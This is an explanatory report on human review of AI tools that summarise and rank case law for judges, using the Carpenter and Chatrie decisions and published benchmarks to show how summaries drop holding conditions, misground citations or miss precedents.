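# Human oversight of AI tools that summarise and organise case law for judges

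## What the tools do with case law, and what it means for a judge to review the result

AI case-law tools find earlier court decisions, summarise them, and group or rank them to give a judge an ordered account of the precedents on a legal question. Clerks, publishers and judges have always done this work by hand, but courts have now begun to give parts of it to large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Human oversight here means any checking a person does before a court relies on the output.

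In October 2025, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that studies how courts work, asked 43 member states about their courts' use of generative AI. Of the 33 that replied, 46% confirmed that their courts use it, according to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Among those, 74% named standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% named custom-built ones; respondents could name both. Summarising documents and other editorial support were among the uses respondents mentioned most. None mentioned estimating the likely outcome of a case. The survey counted states, not judges, so it does not show how many rulings these tools affect, and "documents" may well mean pleadings and case files as often as judgments.

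### Precedents and holdings

In common-law countries such as England, India, Australia and the United States, a higher court's decision on a legal question binds the courts below it, even if a trial judge thinks the decision is wrong. In civil-law countries such as France, Italy and Brazil, courts start from legislation, usually a code, and earlier judgments generally do not bind them. Those judgments still carry weight, and a judge who departs from a settled line of supreme court rulings can expect to be reversed on appeal. Many civil-law countries also make certain rulings formally binding, typically those of a constitutional court.

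Common-law and civil-law judges face somewhat different risks of error. A common-law judge who never sees the controlling case may get the law flatly wrong. A civil-law judge more often needs to know the overall trend in a line of decisions, and three unrepresentative rulings at the top of a list can mislead the judge about that trend even if each summary is accurate.

Only the holding of a judgment can bind later courts. The holding is the rule that the court had to adopt to decide the case, with its conditions and limits. Dicta are remarks that the court did not need for its decision, though judges often find them persuasive. Printed judgments do not label the two, and opposing lawyers routinely disagree about where the holding ends and dicta begin.

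*Carpenter v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in June 2018, shows how much the limits can matter. In 2011 police in Detroit arrested four men over a series of robberies of electronics and phone shops, and one of them named accomplices and handed over phone numbers. Prosecutors obtained location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from two phone companies. These cell-site records show the time and the antenna used whenever a phone connects to a company's network. The prosecutors had court orders but no warrant. The statute they used required only "reasonable grounds" to think the records relevant, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The records put Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies, and he was sentenced to more than 100 years in prison. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that he had shared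 his location with the phone companies and so could not expect it to stay private.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, and that the government will generally need a warrant to do so. The majority called the decision "a narrow one". UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* reproduces the majority's list of issues it left undecided: real-time location data, "tower dumps" of every device that connected to a given antenna, and other business records that happen to reveal where someone was. The majority also said it was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

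There is one more limit, and it sits in a footnote. One phone company had produced 127 days of records; prosecutors had asked the other for seven. The majority held only that "accessing seven days of CSLI constitutes a Fourth Amendment search" (CSLI is cell-site location information) and left shorter periods open. A faithful summary in one sentence would therefore run something like this:

> The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government conducts a Fourth Amendment search when it obtains seven days or more of a person's historical cell-site records from a phone company, and that it generally needs a warrant supported by probable cause to do so.

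People easily leave out the seven days, even without software. SCOTUSblog's *Carpenter v. United States*, a page on a news site devoted to the Court, gives the holding in one sentence without mentioning any length of time. The syllabus, the official digest that the Court's staff publish with each opinion, mentions the 127 days among the facts and omits the seven. The justices have also disagreed about the number. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the majority criticised the principal dissent for repeatedly treating *Carpenter* as a case about 127 days, when the Court "could not have been clearer" that its holding began at a week.

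*Chatrie* also changed the answer to the question that the footnote had reserved. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained from Google up to two hours of location data for phones near the bank. The government argued that collecting data for so short a period was not a search. The Court held that there is no grace period and that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location even for a couple of hours. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful.

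### From a question to a synthesis

Suppose a judge in late 2026 must rule on a case in which police obtained six hours of a suspect's cell-site records without a warrant, and puts the question to a case-law tool. Older databases needed keywords joined by "and" or "or". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* explains that the newer tools accept a question in ordinary English and return summaries. The commission, which advises the Australian state of Victoria, includes judges, their associates and court researchers among the possible users, so the judge who signs the ruling may not be the first person to see the output.

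A typical tool begins by retrieving decisions. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents from a database and a language model writes its answer from them. The builders first split each decision into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the judge's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

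A passage can be worded much like a judge's question without being good authority. In 2024 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled in *Chatrie* that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in "two hours' worth of Location History data". That passage closely matches a question about six hours of location data, but the Supreme Court has since rejected its conclusion and vacated the appeals court's judgment. The Supreme Court's opinion is mostly about Google's records and a geofence warrant, so a search that relies on the term "cell-site" may rank it low or miss it.

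Two measures describe how well retrieval works. Precision is the share of returned cases that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant cases that the tool returned. If ten decisions in the database bear on the question, and the tool returns eight decisions of which six are relevant, then

precision = 6 / 8 = 75%, and recall = 6 / 10 = 60%.

A judge who reads all eight decisions can work out the precision but not the recall, because the tool doesn't show the four missing decisions and nothing in the eight indicates that they exist. To estimate recall, someone has to search in a different way.

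Next the model summarises each decision. In *Carpenter*, the obvious sentence to extract is the one beginning "we hold", which states that a person keeps a legitimate expectation of privacy in the record of his movements. The number of days is in a footnote at the end of the same paragraph, so a system that strips out footnotes, or stores them as separate passages, loses that condition before the model starts writing the summary.

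Other passages in the document are also easy to mistake for the court's ruling. The majority recites the Sixth Circuit's ruling and the government's arguments at length in order to reject them. Four dissents follow the majority opinion, in the same confident legal prose. Alito (2018), in *Carpenter v. United States*, argued that the order to the phone companies was "the functional equivalent of a subpoena for documents", and so needed no probable cause, which reads just like a rule of law when taken out of context.

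People usually call such errors hallucinations, meaning output stated as fact without support in the source. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something false to it. A dropped condition fits neither description well. Every word of the shortened sentence may have a counterpart in the opinion, so a reader or program checking for invented material can miss the omission.

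Then the tool groups or ranks what it has found. The *Carpenter* majority placed the case where two lines of precedent meet. One concerns tracking people's movements, by a beeper in a container or a GPS device on a car. The other concerns records that people have handed to third parties such as banks and phone companies, for which the Court had earlier found no protection. A tool that files each decision under a single heading must put *Carpenter* in one line or the other. If it files the case under tracking, a judge who opens only the group on third-party records may see just the older bank and telephone cases and conclude that the government wins. Ranking by how often later courts have cited a decision can also mislead, because it favours *Carpenter*, with eight years of citations, over *Chatrie*, with a few months.

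The tool's last step is to write a synthesis, a few paragraphs on the state of the law with citations attached. If the model writes it from the summaries rather than the opinions, it cannot restore a condition that a summary dropped. It can also cite a real case for a proposition the case does not support, an error known as a misgrounded citation. CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the commission's advisory board on AI, states that general-purpose models give judges and lawyers "fairly well sourced" information, especially with retrieval, that is "generally not correctly interpreted". That was the opinion of five experts in January 2025, not a measurement, and the models have improved since. Still, it identifies the weak point, which is that retrieval gives the model real cases to cite but does not ensure that the model interprets them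 correctly.

### Five faulty summaries and four checks

A reviewer can ask four questions about any precedent that a tool supplies. Is the case real (existence)? Does it support the tool's description of it (support)? Is a relevant case or qualification missing (completeness)? Is the case still good law (status)? These categories are a working way to sort errors, not a legal test. They are useful because each check requires different work, and passing one is very little evidence of passing the others. The table applies the four questions to five bad summaries of *Carpenter*.

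| Fault | Faulty summary | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition dropped | The Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain a person's cell-site records. | Completeness: the footnote confines the holding to seven days or more, and the word "generally" has gone. |
| Outcome reversed | The Court held that Carpenter had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records he had shared with his phone company, and upheld his conviction. | Support: this was the Sixth Circuit's ruling, which the Court reversed. |
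| Dissent reported as holding | The Court held that an order to hand over cell-site records works like a subpoena and needs no probable cause. | Support: the passage comes from a dissent. |
| Dicta reported as holding | The Court held that police may obtain cell-site records without a warrant in an emergency. | Support: the case involved no emergency, and the majority remarked only that one may justify a search without a warrant. |
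| Later treatment ignored | Whether police carry out a search when they obtain only a few hours of phone location data remains an open question. | Status: the Court rejected the idea of a grace period in June 2026. |

Checking that the case exists catches none of the five errors, because *Carpenter* is a real case, correctly cited, and a clerk who searches for it in a database will find it. Fabricated cases have put lawyers in the news, but they are the easiest error to catch, and a court that checks only for them is still exposed to the others.

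Checking support takes longer, because someone has to open the opinion and find the passage. For the reversed outcome, the reviewer only needs to glance at the last line, "reversed and remanded". For the dissent, the reviewer must notice whose opinion the passage belongs to. The emergency remark is harder still, because the words appear almost word for word in the majority opinion. To see that they are dicta, the reviewer has to know what facts were before the Court and reason about what it needed to decide. A court assistant without legal training could do the first two checks but would probably fail at the third.

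The dropped condition is the error a conscientious reviewer is most likely to miss. Someone checking that the government needs a warrant for cell-site records will find a sentence in the opinion that seems to confirm it, and will stop there. The completeness check requires the reviewer to keep reading for anything that would show the summary to be too broad. *Chatrie* has since made this particular omission less harmful, but the summary still misstates what the Court decided in 2018, and a judge who relied on it in 2025 would have treated an open question as settled.

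Checking completeness also means looking for cases missing from the list, which reading the listed cases will not reveal. The reviewer needs a second search, using other words or another database. To check a case's status, the reviewer needs a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and marks those that overrule or limit it. Someone still has to read the later decision. A warning flag on *Carpenter*, for example, would be misleading, because *Chatrie* followed it and extended its reasoning to fill the gap it had left.

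### Nominal and substantive review

The value of a person's approval of any of these outputs depends on what errors they could have found. Nominal review is approval by someone who lacks the time, sources, knowledge or authority to find the output wrong. In substantive review, someone able and free to reject the output checks it against the original sources, and that check could change the result.

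The contrast comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects for them. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to evade the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer decides. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in guidance revised in February 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

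Article 22 will seldom govern a judge's research tool directly, since the tool describes the law and the judge then decides about the person. The guidance still works well as a test of the judge's review. A judge is free to overrule the tool and is usually competent to do so, but she may lack "all the relevant data". If she has only the tool's summary of *Carpenter*, she does not have the footnote, and no legal skill will let her infer it. A clerk with forty summaries to approve by the afternoon lacks time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion because a machine produced it, makes both problems worse, but the review would be nominal even without it.

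FindLaw's page on *Carpenter v. United States* has a summary labelled "Written with the help of AI", followed by the name of a lawyer who reviewed it and a date in November 2024. The summary calls *Carpenter* a "2024 case", though the opinion on the same page is dated June 22, 2018. It also says that the ruling "allows" access without a warrant in emergencies, which turns the majority's cautious remark into a rule, and it mentions the 127 days but not the seven. Much of the rest is right, including the exclusion of real-time tracking and tower dumps. Outsiders cannot know what the reviewer did or who introduced the wrong year. But comparing the summary with the opinion a few paragraphs further down would have caught that error, and readers cannot tell from the label whether anyone made the comparison.

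The tool can still save time when a judge reviews its results substantively, because a ruling usually rests on a handful of precedents. She can use a ranked list of forty decisions to choose which ones to open, then closely read the three her ruling relies on. The tool saves her the sorting. The risk is in the decisions she never opens, so a second search by another route matters more than a careful reading of all forty. If she had to read every opinion in full, search again and run each case through a citator, the tool would save her no time, which is a good reason to doubt claims of large time savings that assume full checking.

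The judge's own duties set much the same limit. The first is to decide personally, and CEPEJ has a rule that judges should not delegate decision-making, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. Judges have always had help with research, and using a clerk's memo does not delegate the decision to the clerk. But a judge can ask the clerk which databases she searched and why she left a case out. A chatbot asked the same question generates more text, and the judge has nothing to compare it with unless the builders keep a log of the searches.

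Whether a summary is help or delegation depends on what the parties dispute. If they agree on what *Carpenter* means and argue over whether the police had consent, a summary does little harm. But if they dispute whether *Carpenter* covers six hours of records, a judge who adopts the tool's statement on that point has delegated the decision to the tool. CEPEJ's advisory board draws a similar line between writing support and decision support, and notes that adding retrieval to a language model moves it towards decision support.

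The other duty is to give reasons. In Europe it forms part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as the Strasbourg court interprets it, and common-law judges routinely publish reasons in contested rulings on law. Reasons allow the losing party to see why it lost and an appeal court to find mistakes. They make it easy to catch a citation that doesn't support the judge's claim. If a judge writes that *Carpenter* requires no probable cause, the other side's lawyer will open the opinion and find that the claim comes from the dissent. Omissions are much harder to catch. A judge who has never heard of *Chatrie* can cite *Carpenter* correctly, quote the footnote word for word and conclude that six hours of records remain an open question. Every case cited in that ruling would exist and support the point it was cited for. Only a reader who already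 knew of *Chatrie* would notice that it was missing, and the parties' lawyers may have missed it too, particularly if they searched with the same product.

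## How often AI summaries and research tools misstate or miss precedents

Most published measurements of these errors cover general chatbots and research products sold to lawyers, and few cover judges' own systems. The two most detailed studies tested models and products from 2023 and 2024, which their makers have since replaced, so their error rates are out of date, though later work still uses their methods.

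### Chatbots and research tools up to 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately four general-purpose models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) could answer questions about American case law without searching a database. The researchers sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and wrote 14 kinds of question, ranging from whether a case exists to what its central holding is. Existing databases record the correct answers for nine of the 14. On those nine combined, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, not counting refusals to answer as errors.

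No database records the holding of every case, so the researchers checked those answers for contradictions instead. They asked a model the same question twice, with its randomness setting turned up, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. The method misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer twice, so it gives a minimum error rate. On 100 cases per court level, GPT-4's two answers about the central holding contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 77% of district court cases and 83% of appeals court cases. Two of the researchers rechecked 100 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4 about as well as they agreed with each other.

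GPT-4 also did poorly on questions about whether a case was still good law. It gave the wrong year of overruling for between 73% and 81% of 279 overruled Supreme Court cases, depending on the prompt. The researchers also asked when the Court had overruled 1,000 cases that it has never overruled, and GPT-4 gave a year for 53% of them. All four models did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases, and most did markedly better on the Supreme Court's best-known decisions than on obscure ones, which a trial judge is more likely to need help with.

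Legal publishers answered such results by saying that their own products searched a database of real law first. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that defence between March and May 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions that the tools failed. They wrote or adapted 162 questions and took 40 word for word from an existing legal benchmark and a set of bar exam practice questions. Eighty were general research questions; 70 concerned disagreements between courts, overruled cases or recent changes; 22 contained a false premise; and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

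The researchers then scored every answer by hand on two scales. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement of law or fact. If an answer was correct, they checked its citations and called it "misgrounded" if the citations did not support it. Their example is the true statement that the U.S. Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They classed refusals, and correct answers without citations for the key points, separately as incomplete. A fourth scorer, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 answers and reached the same result on 85% of them.

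| Product (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The last row shows why a hallucination rate means little by itself. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's in-house lawyers, and 62% of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of the rest were hallucinated.

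Several of the errors stated the opposite of the law. Westlaw's tool reported that in *Robers v. United States* the Supreme Court had counted collateral as a return of "any part" of a fraudulently obtained loan, when the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Checking only that the cited cases exist would not have caught either error.

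Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, because those are the ones people research, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. They said they were testing whether retrieval had solved hallucination, not estimating how often users encounter it. They also failed any answer that contained a single false sentence, which put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. This strict rule is probably right for judges, since a judge may rely on the one sentence that is false.

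### Tests of newer tools

By July 2025 the comparison with human researchers had changed. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, compares four AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions of American law. Three are specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and the fourth is ChatGPT with web search. A group of large law firms supplied the questions, reference answers and the authorities they expected to see. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

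Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the three legal products averaged 80%, as did ChatGPT. The products beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by 31 points on average. Where the lawyers did better, they led by nine points on average.

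A product could score 80% for accuracy without getting four in five answers right, because graders gave each answer up to three points. An answer with small misinterpretations or omissions could still earn two if it reached the correct conclusion, and an omission that graders thought "minor and not misleading" lost no points. A summary of *Carpenter* that left out the seven days might have kept full marks if the reference answer did not mention them. A product that gave no answer scored zero, the same as for a wrong answer. A lawyer paying for a research tool may accept treating the two alike, but a judge is far better off with no answer than with a false one, and she cannot tell from the score which she would get.

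The prompts also told the products where to look ("Search federal case law to answer this question"), which removed part of the task. A trade-press article, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, points out that all the market leaders are missing, so the report does not cover the products that most American courts and firms know. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that an earlier round, in February 2025, included Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, but on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and it discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. The report is still good evidence that unaided lawyers are not a gold standard, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a current tool misstates a holding.

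The most recent figures on that point come from *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026), which used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 test items from American opinions. Each item is a passage in which a court cites an earlier case and states its holding in brackets, with the bracketed words blanked out. The model must choose the missing holding from five options. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 items with a similarly worded one from another case and gave the models a sixth option, "none of these".

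Of the six text-generating models in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. It chose the right holding 88% of the time in the ordinary version. When the right holding was missing, it still picked a wrong one in 38% of items, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did so in 86%. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of items where the right one was missing, but it also answered "none" in 26% of items where the right one was there. The text-generating models wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time.

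Most of the models tested were small and cheap and ran on a low reasoning setting, and larger ones may well do better. The test also treats a later judge's one-line descriptions as the correct answers. These can leave out conditions, so a model may choose the "right" option and still give the reader an overbroad rule.

The same kind of error appears in court records. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no such errors or had errors that went unnoticed. Courts also can't assume that newer models will reduce the problem, because Demir reports a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations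 did not fall steadily.

No published test appears to measure the error rate of the 2026 Westlaw and Lexis assistants on case-law questions, or of any commercial product when judges use it.

### Scoring summaries of judgments

A court that wants to test a summarising tool on thousands of judgments will be tempted to score the results automatically. The traditional method compares the tool's summary with one that a person wrote and counts the words they share. Take the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox*, which Westlaw's tool turned upside down in the 2024 test, and suppose that the human summary reads:

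> The Court held that the policy on fleeting expletives was not arbitrary and capricious.

Drop the word "not", and the summary is false. All 13 of its remaining words still appear in the 14-word original. Precision, in this setting the share of the new summary's words that match, is 100%. Recall, the share of the original's words that it contains, is 13/14, or 93%. The usual combined score, called F1, is

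F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 96%.

The sentence "The justices rejected a claim that regulators had acted irrationally over isolated swearing on air" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only three words with the original ("the", "that" and "on") and scores 21%.

The method also takes few points off a summary that states a holding too broadly. If the human summary is "The government generally needs a warrant to obtain seven days or more of a person's cell-site records", and the tool leaves out "generally" and "seven days or more of", the score is still 79%. The score does not show whether the tool dropped a legal condition or harmlessly trimmed the wording, because the method gives a legal condition no more weight than any other group of words.

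Another shortcut is to have a second language model do the grading. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) describes a system that retrieves decisions on a provision of the German Civil Code, groups them and writes a commentary with citations, which is close to what a court would want from a tool that systematises case law. Human graders and a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the commentaries from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Every system levelled off at about 3.5 on whether each citation supported the sentence before it. The human and automatic scores were closest on that criterion. They differed more on the others, especially for the provision on unjust enrichment, where people gave high marks and the model low ones. These differences led the researchers to doubt automatic grading in general.

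Unlike either shortcut, expert graders can open the judgment and ask what the court had to decide. They are slow, and they need a method because fluent legal prose is persuasive even to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish study, gave models the exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. It reports that the judgments the models wrote seemed formally correct at first glance, even to the expert jury, but on a closer reading none was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions.

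Researchers have begun to develop methods that require experts to look for what a summary leaves out. For *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025), legal scholars and students checked structured summaries of 50 Indian judgments field by field and marked false negatives, meaning information the summary should have captured but did not. Such checking can be laborious, as one judgment in that project runs to more than 108,000 words. In Switzerland, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had three legally trained annotators rate nine summaries of each of ten court cases on a seven-point scale for whether they included the key facts and the legal reasoning. Legal experts also scored summaries for PRODIGIT, an Italian project for the tax courts covered in a later section.

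A checklist can show whether a summary left out a detail of the procedure or a condition of the holding, which a seven-point rating cannot. *Gavel* (2026) scores long summaries of legal cases against a list of items that a good summary should contain, so each omission can be counted. Its annotators needed about an hour per summary and no formal legal training, because they were looking for items already on the list in summaries written for lay readers. To test summaries of precedents in the same way, a lawyer would first have to read each judgment and list the question, the outcome, the rule, and every condition on the rule. The list for *Carpenter* would include "seven days" as a separate item.

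None of these studies reports how often a current model omits a condition from a holding, so a court that wanted this figure would have to measure it itself.

### Counting the cases that are missing

Omitted cases need a different count. Suppose that 12 decisions control a question and a tool returns ten items, nine of them relevant. Then

precision = 9 / 10 = 90%, and recall = 9 / 12 = 75%.

A clerk who checks all ten items and removes the irrelevant one raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 75% because none of the ten reveals the three missing cases. If the clerk truthfully reports that she has checked every item, the judge may easily take her to mean that the list is complete.

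Testers measure a tool's recall, the share of controlling cases it finds, against an answer key prepared before the tool runs. They collect questions for which specialists have already identified the controlling cases, put those questions to the tool, and count how many of the listed cases it returns. Average recall can make the tool look better than it is. A tool that finds 11 of 12 cases has 92% recall, but the case it missed may have overruled the others. A court would do well to mark the decisive authority for each question and report separately how often the tool missed it.

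The published tests only partly measure how often tools miss relevant precedents. Vals AI's graders looked for the authorities in the reference answer, but they combined the result with the relevance and validity of the other citations in a single mark, so nobody can calculate recall from it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of using models in judicial work, gives the model a set of cases presented as search results and has it identify the pertinent ones. This tests how well the model selects from those cases, not whether a search missed any.

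The answer keys used to test these tools also have gaps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested Westlaw AI, Lexis+ AI and a research system called STARA on questions about unemployment statutes, not cases, in all 50 US states, using a key compiled by the U.S. Department of Labor. STARA did best, with 83% accuracy. When the researchers checked its apparent false alarms against the state codes, they found that many were valid provisions the department had overlooked. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. A gap in the key can also make a tool look better than it is, because an authority that both the key and the tool have missed is not counted as an error. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) argues that many legal test sets have poor labels because their makers did not properly involve legal experts.

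A judge deciding a case has no complete list of relevant precedents to check a search against, but she can roughly estimate how many it missed by running a second search with a different method. Suppose the first search finds nine relevant cases, the second finds eight, and six appear in both. The first search found six of the second's eight cases, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all relevant cases, there are about 9 / 0.75 = 12 in total. The two searches together found 11, so perhaps one is still missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches miss cases independently. Two products that both rank by similarity of wording will tend to miss the same cases, which makes the estimate too low.

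### Retrieval from a verified database

Vendors have long argued that a tool which answers only from a checked collection of real law removes the risk of hallucination. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Test results partly support the claim. Magesh and colleagues found that the retrieval tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. In the Vals AI test, the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their authorities, although ChatGPT could search the web. Retrieval makes an invented case less likely and gives the reviewer a link to open.

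Retrieval does less to prevent errors other than invented citations. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that tools with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or structurally incomplete, whereas earlier tools invented documents. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a dissent, a blog post and a controlling statute may all be genuine but do not support the same claims. LexisNexis's slogan could be literally true of a tool that linked to the same famous case in every answer, whether or not the case was relevant.

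In their 2024 test, Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool had retrieved with the answer it wrote to find where errors arose. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful documents and then misread them, and errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. It reported, for instance, that a court had recognised the property rights of players in an online game, when the court was describing what the defendant company had announced. A better database would not have prevented that error, because the tool had already retrieved the right page.

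Legal authority also depends on facts that the text of a decision may not contain, such as whether a higher court has since reversed it. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list what a system would have to get right: which court binds which, which version of a law was in force at the time, and whether a special rule displaces a general one. They expect retrieval and similar techniques to help with narrow parts of this. Their paper does not measure errors, but its argument fits those found in the 2024 test. Ask Practical Law AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited three articles that all discussed the change.

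A closed collection can also become out of date. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT cited better authorities than the legal products on only one type of question, which required the latest information. The legal products often search only their own databases.

If the controlling case is missing from the database, or the search doesn't rank it highly enough, the model can only choose a wrong case or report that it found no match. Demir's altered items reproduce this situation, and the text-generating models often chose a wrong holding. One remedy in the same study was to accept an answer only when a text-generating model and a decision model agreed, and to send everything else to a person. This halved the wrong citations of the best text-generating model but left more items for people to check.

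Some design choices make checking harder. Westlaw's 2024 tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software removed any citation with a red warning flag but kept the sentence it supported. If so, a feature meant to protect users from bad law made it harder for them to see that the case had been overruled.

Software that checks citations afterwards is improving but still raises many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, working step by step with search tools, found 84% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55%. If both figures come from the same pooled count, its precision was about 41%, so a clerk checking its warnings would find that about six in ten were false alarms. All five models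 had trouble with subtler errors.

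## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

No published experiment appears to have given judges a mix of correct and incorrect AI summaries of precedents and counted how many errors the judges found. The closest evidence comes from law students who reviewed other kinds of AI output. The one large trial with judges measured how many cases their courts resolved, not how many errors the judges caught.

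Psychologists studied how people check machines long before language models existed. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants who had it did worse at monitoring than those who did not. They made two kinds of error, both examples of automation bias. They followed the computer's recommendations even when other, accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission), and they missed events that the computer had not pointed out (errors of omission).

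A judge using a case-law tool makes an error of commission if she adopts a line from a *Carpenter* dissent because the tool presented it as the holding, and an error of omission if she never looks for *Chatrie* because the tool did not list it.

### Law students with the sources in front of them

The most detailed recent experiment concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant does not respond to the lawsuit, and in the Los Angeles court only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. With no opposing lawyer looking for mistakes, the court's own review is usually the only check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. Of these, 4% had defects that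 should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case file, which averages 55 pages.

The researchers then built a GPT-4.1 assistant that checks a file against seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a short explanation, and links to quotations highlighted in the original documents. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant on 12 cases each. Both groups had the full files and up to ten minutes per case.

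With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and reviewed cases about a quarter faster. When a case had a defect that should have blocked judgment, unaided students rejected it in 8 of 11 reviews and assisted students in 9 of 11. For inconsistencies in the amount, the figures were 11 of 18 and 17 of 18. Assisted students did slightly worse on problems with the debtor's address, catching 12 of 19, compared with 13 of 19 for unaided students.

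Those counts concern defects in the plaintiffs' papers. Students caught most of the assistant's own mistakes. But for several requirements, there were a few cases in which an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unaided student got the answer right. With links to the evidence, students accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they still accepted some.

Precedents would probably be harder to review. Most of the seven requirements ask for facts in a closed file, such as the date of the last payment, which a student can confirm quickly. The requirement that called for the most reasoning was proof of who had owned the debt at each stage. Students caught three of six defects of this kind with or without the assistant, though six is too few to support a conclusion. The assistant also retrieved only four or ten pages for each question, so a student who opened just the linked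 page would see the evidence for a recommendation and miss a page elsewhere in the file that contradicted it. Similarly, a reviewer who read only the passage linked from a case summary could miss that the summary had dropped a condition of the holding stated elsewhere in the judgment.

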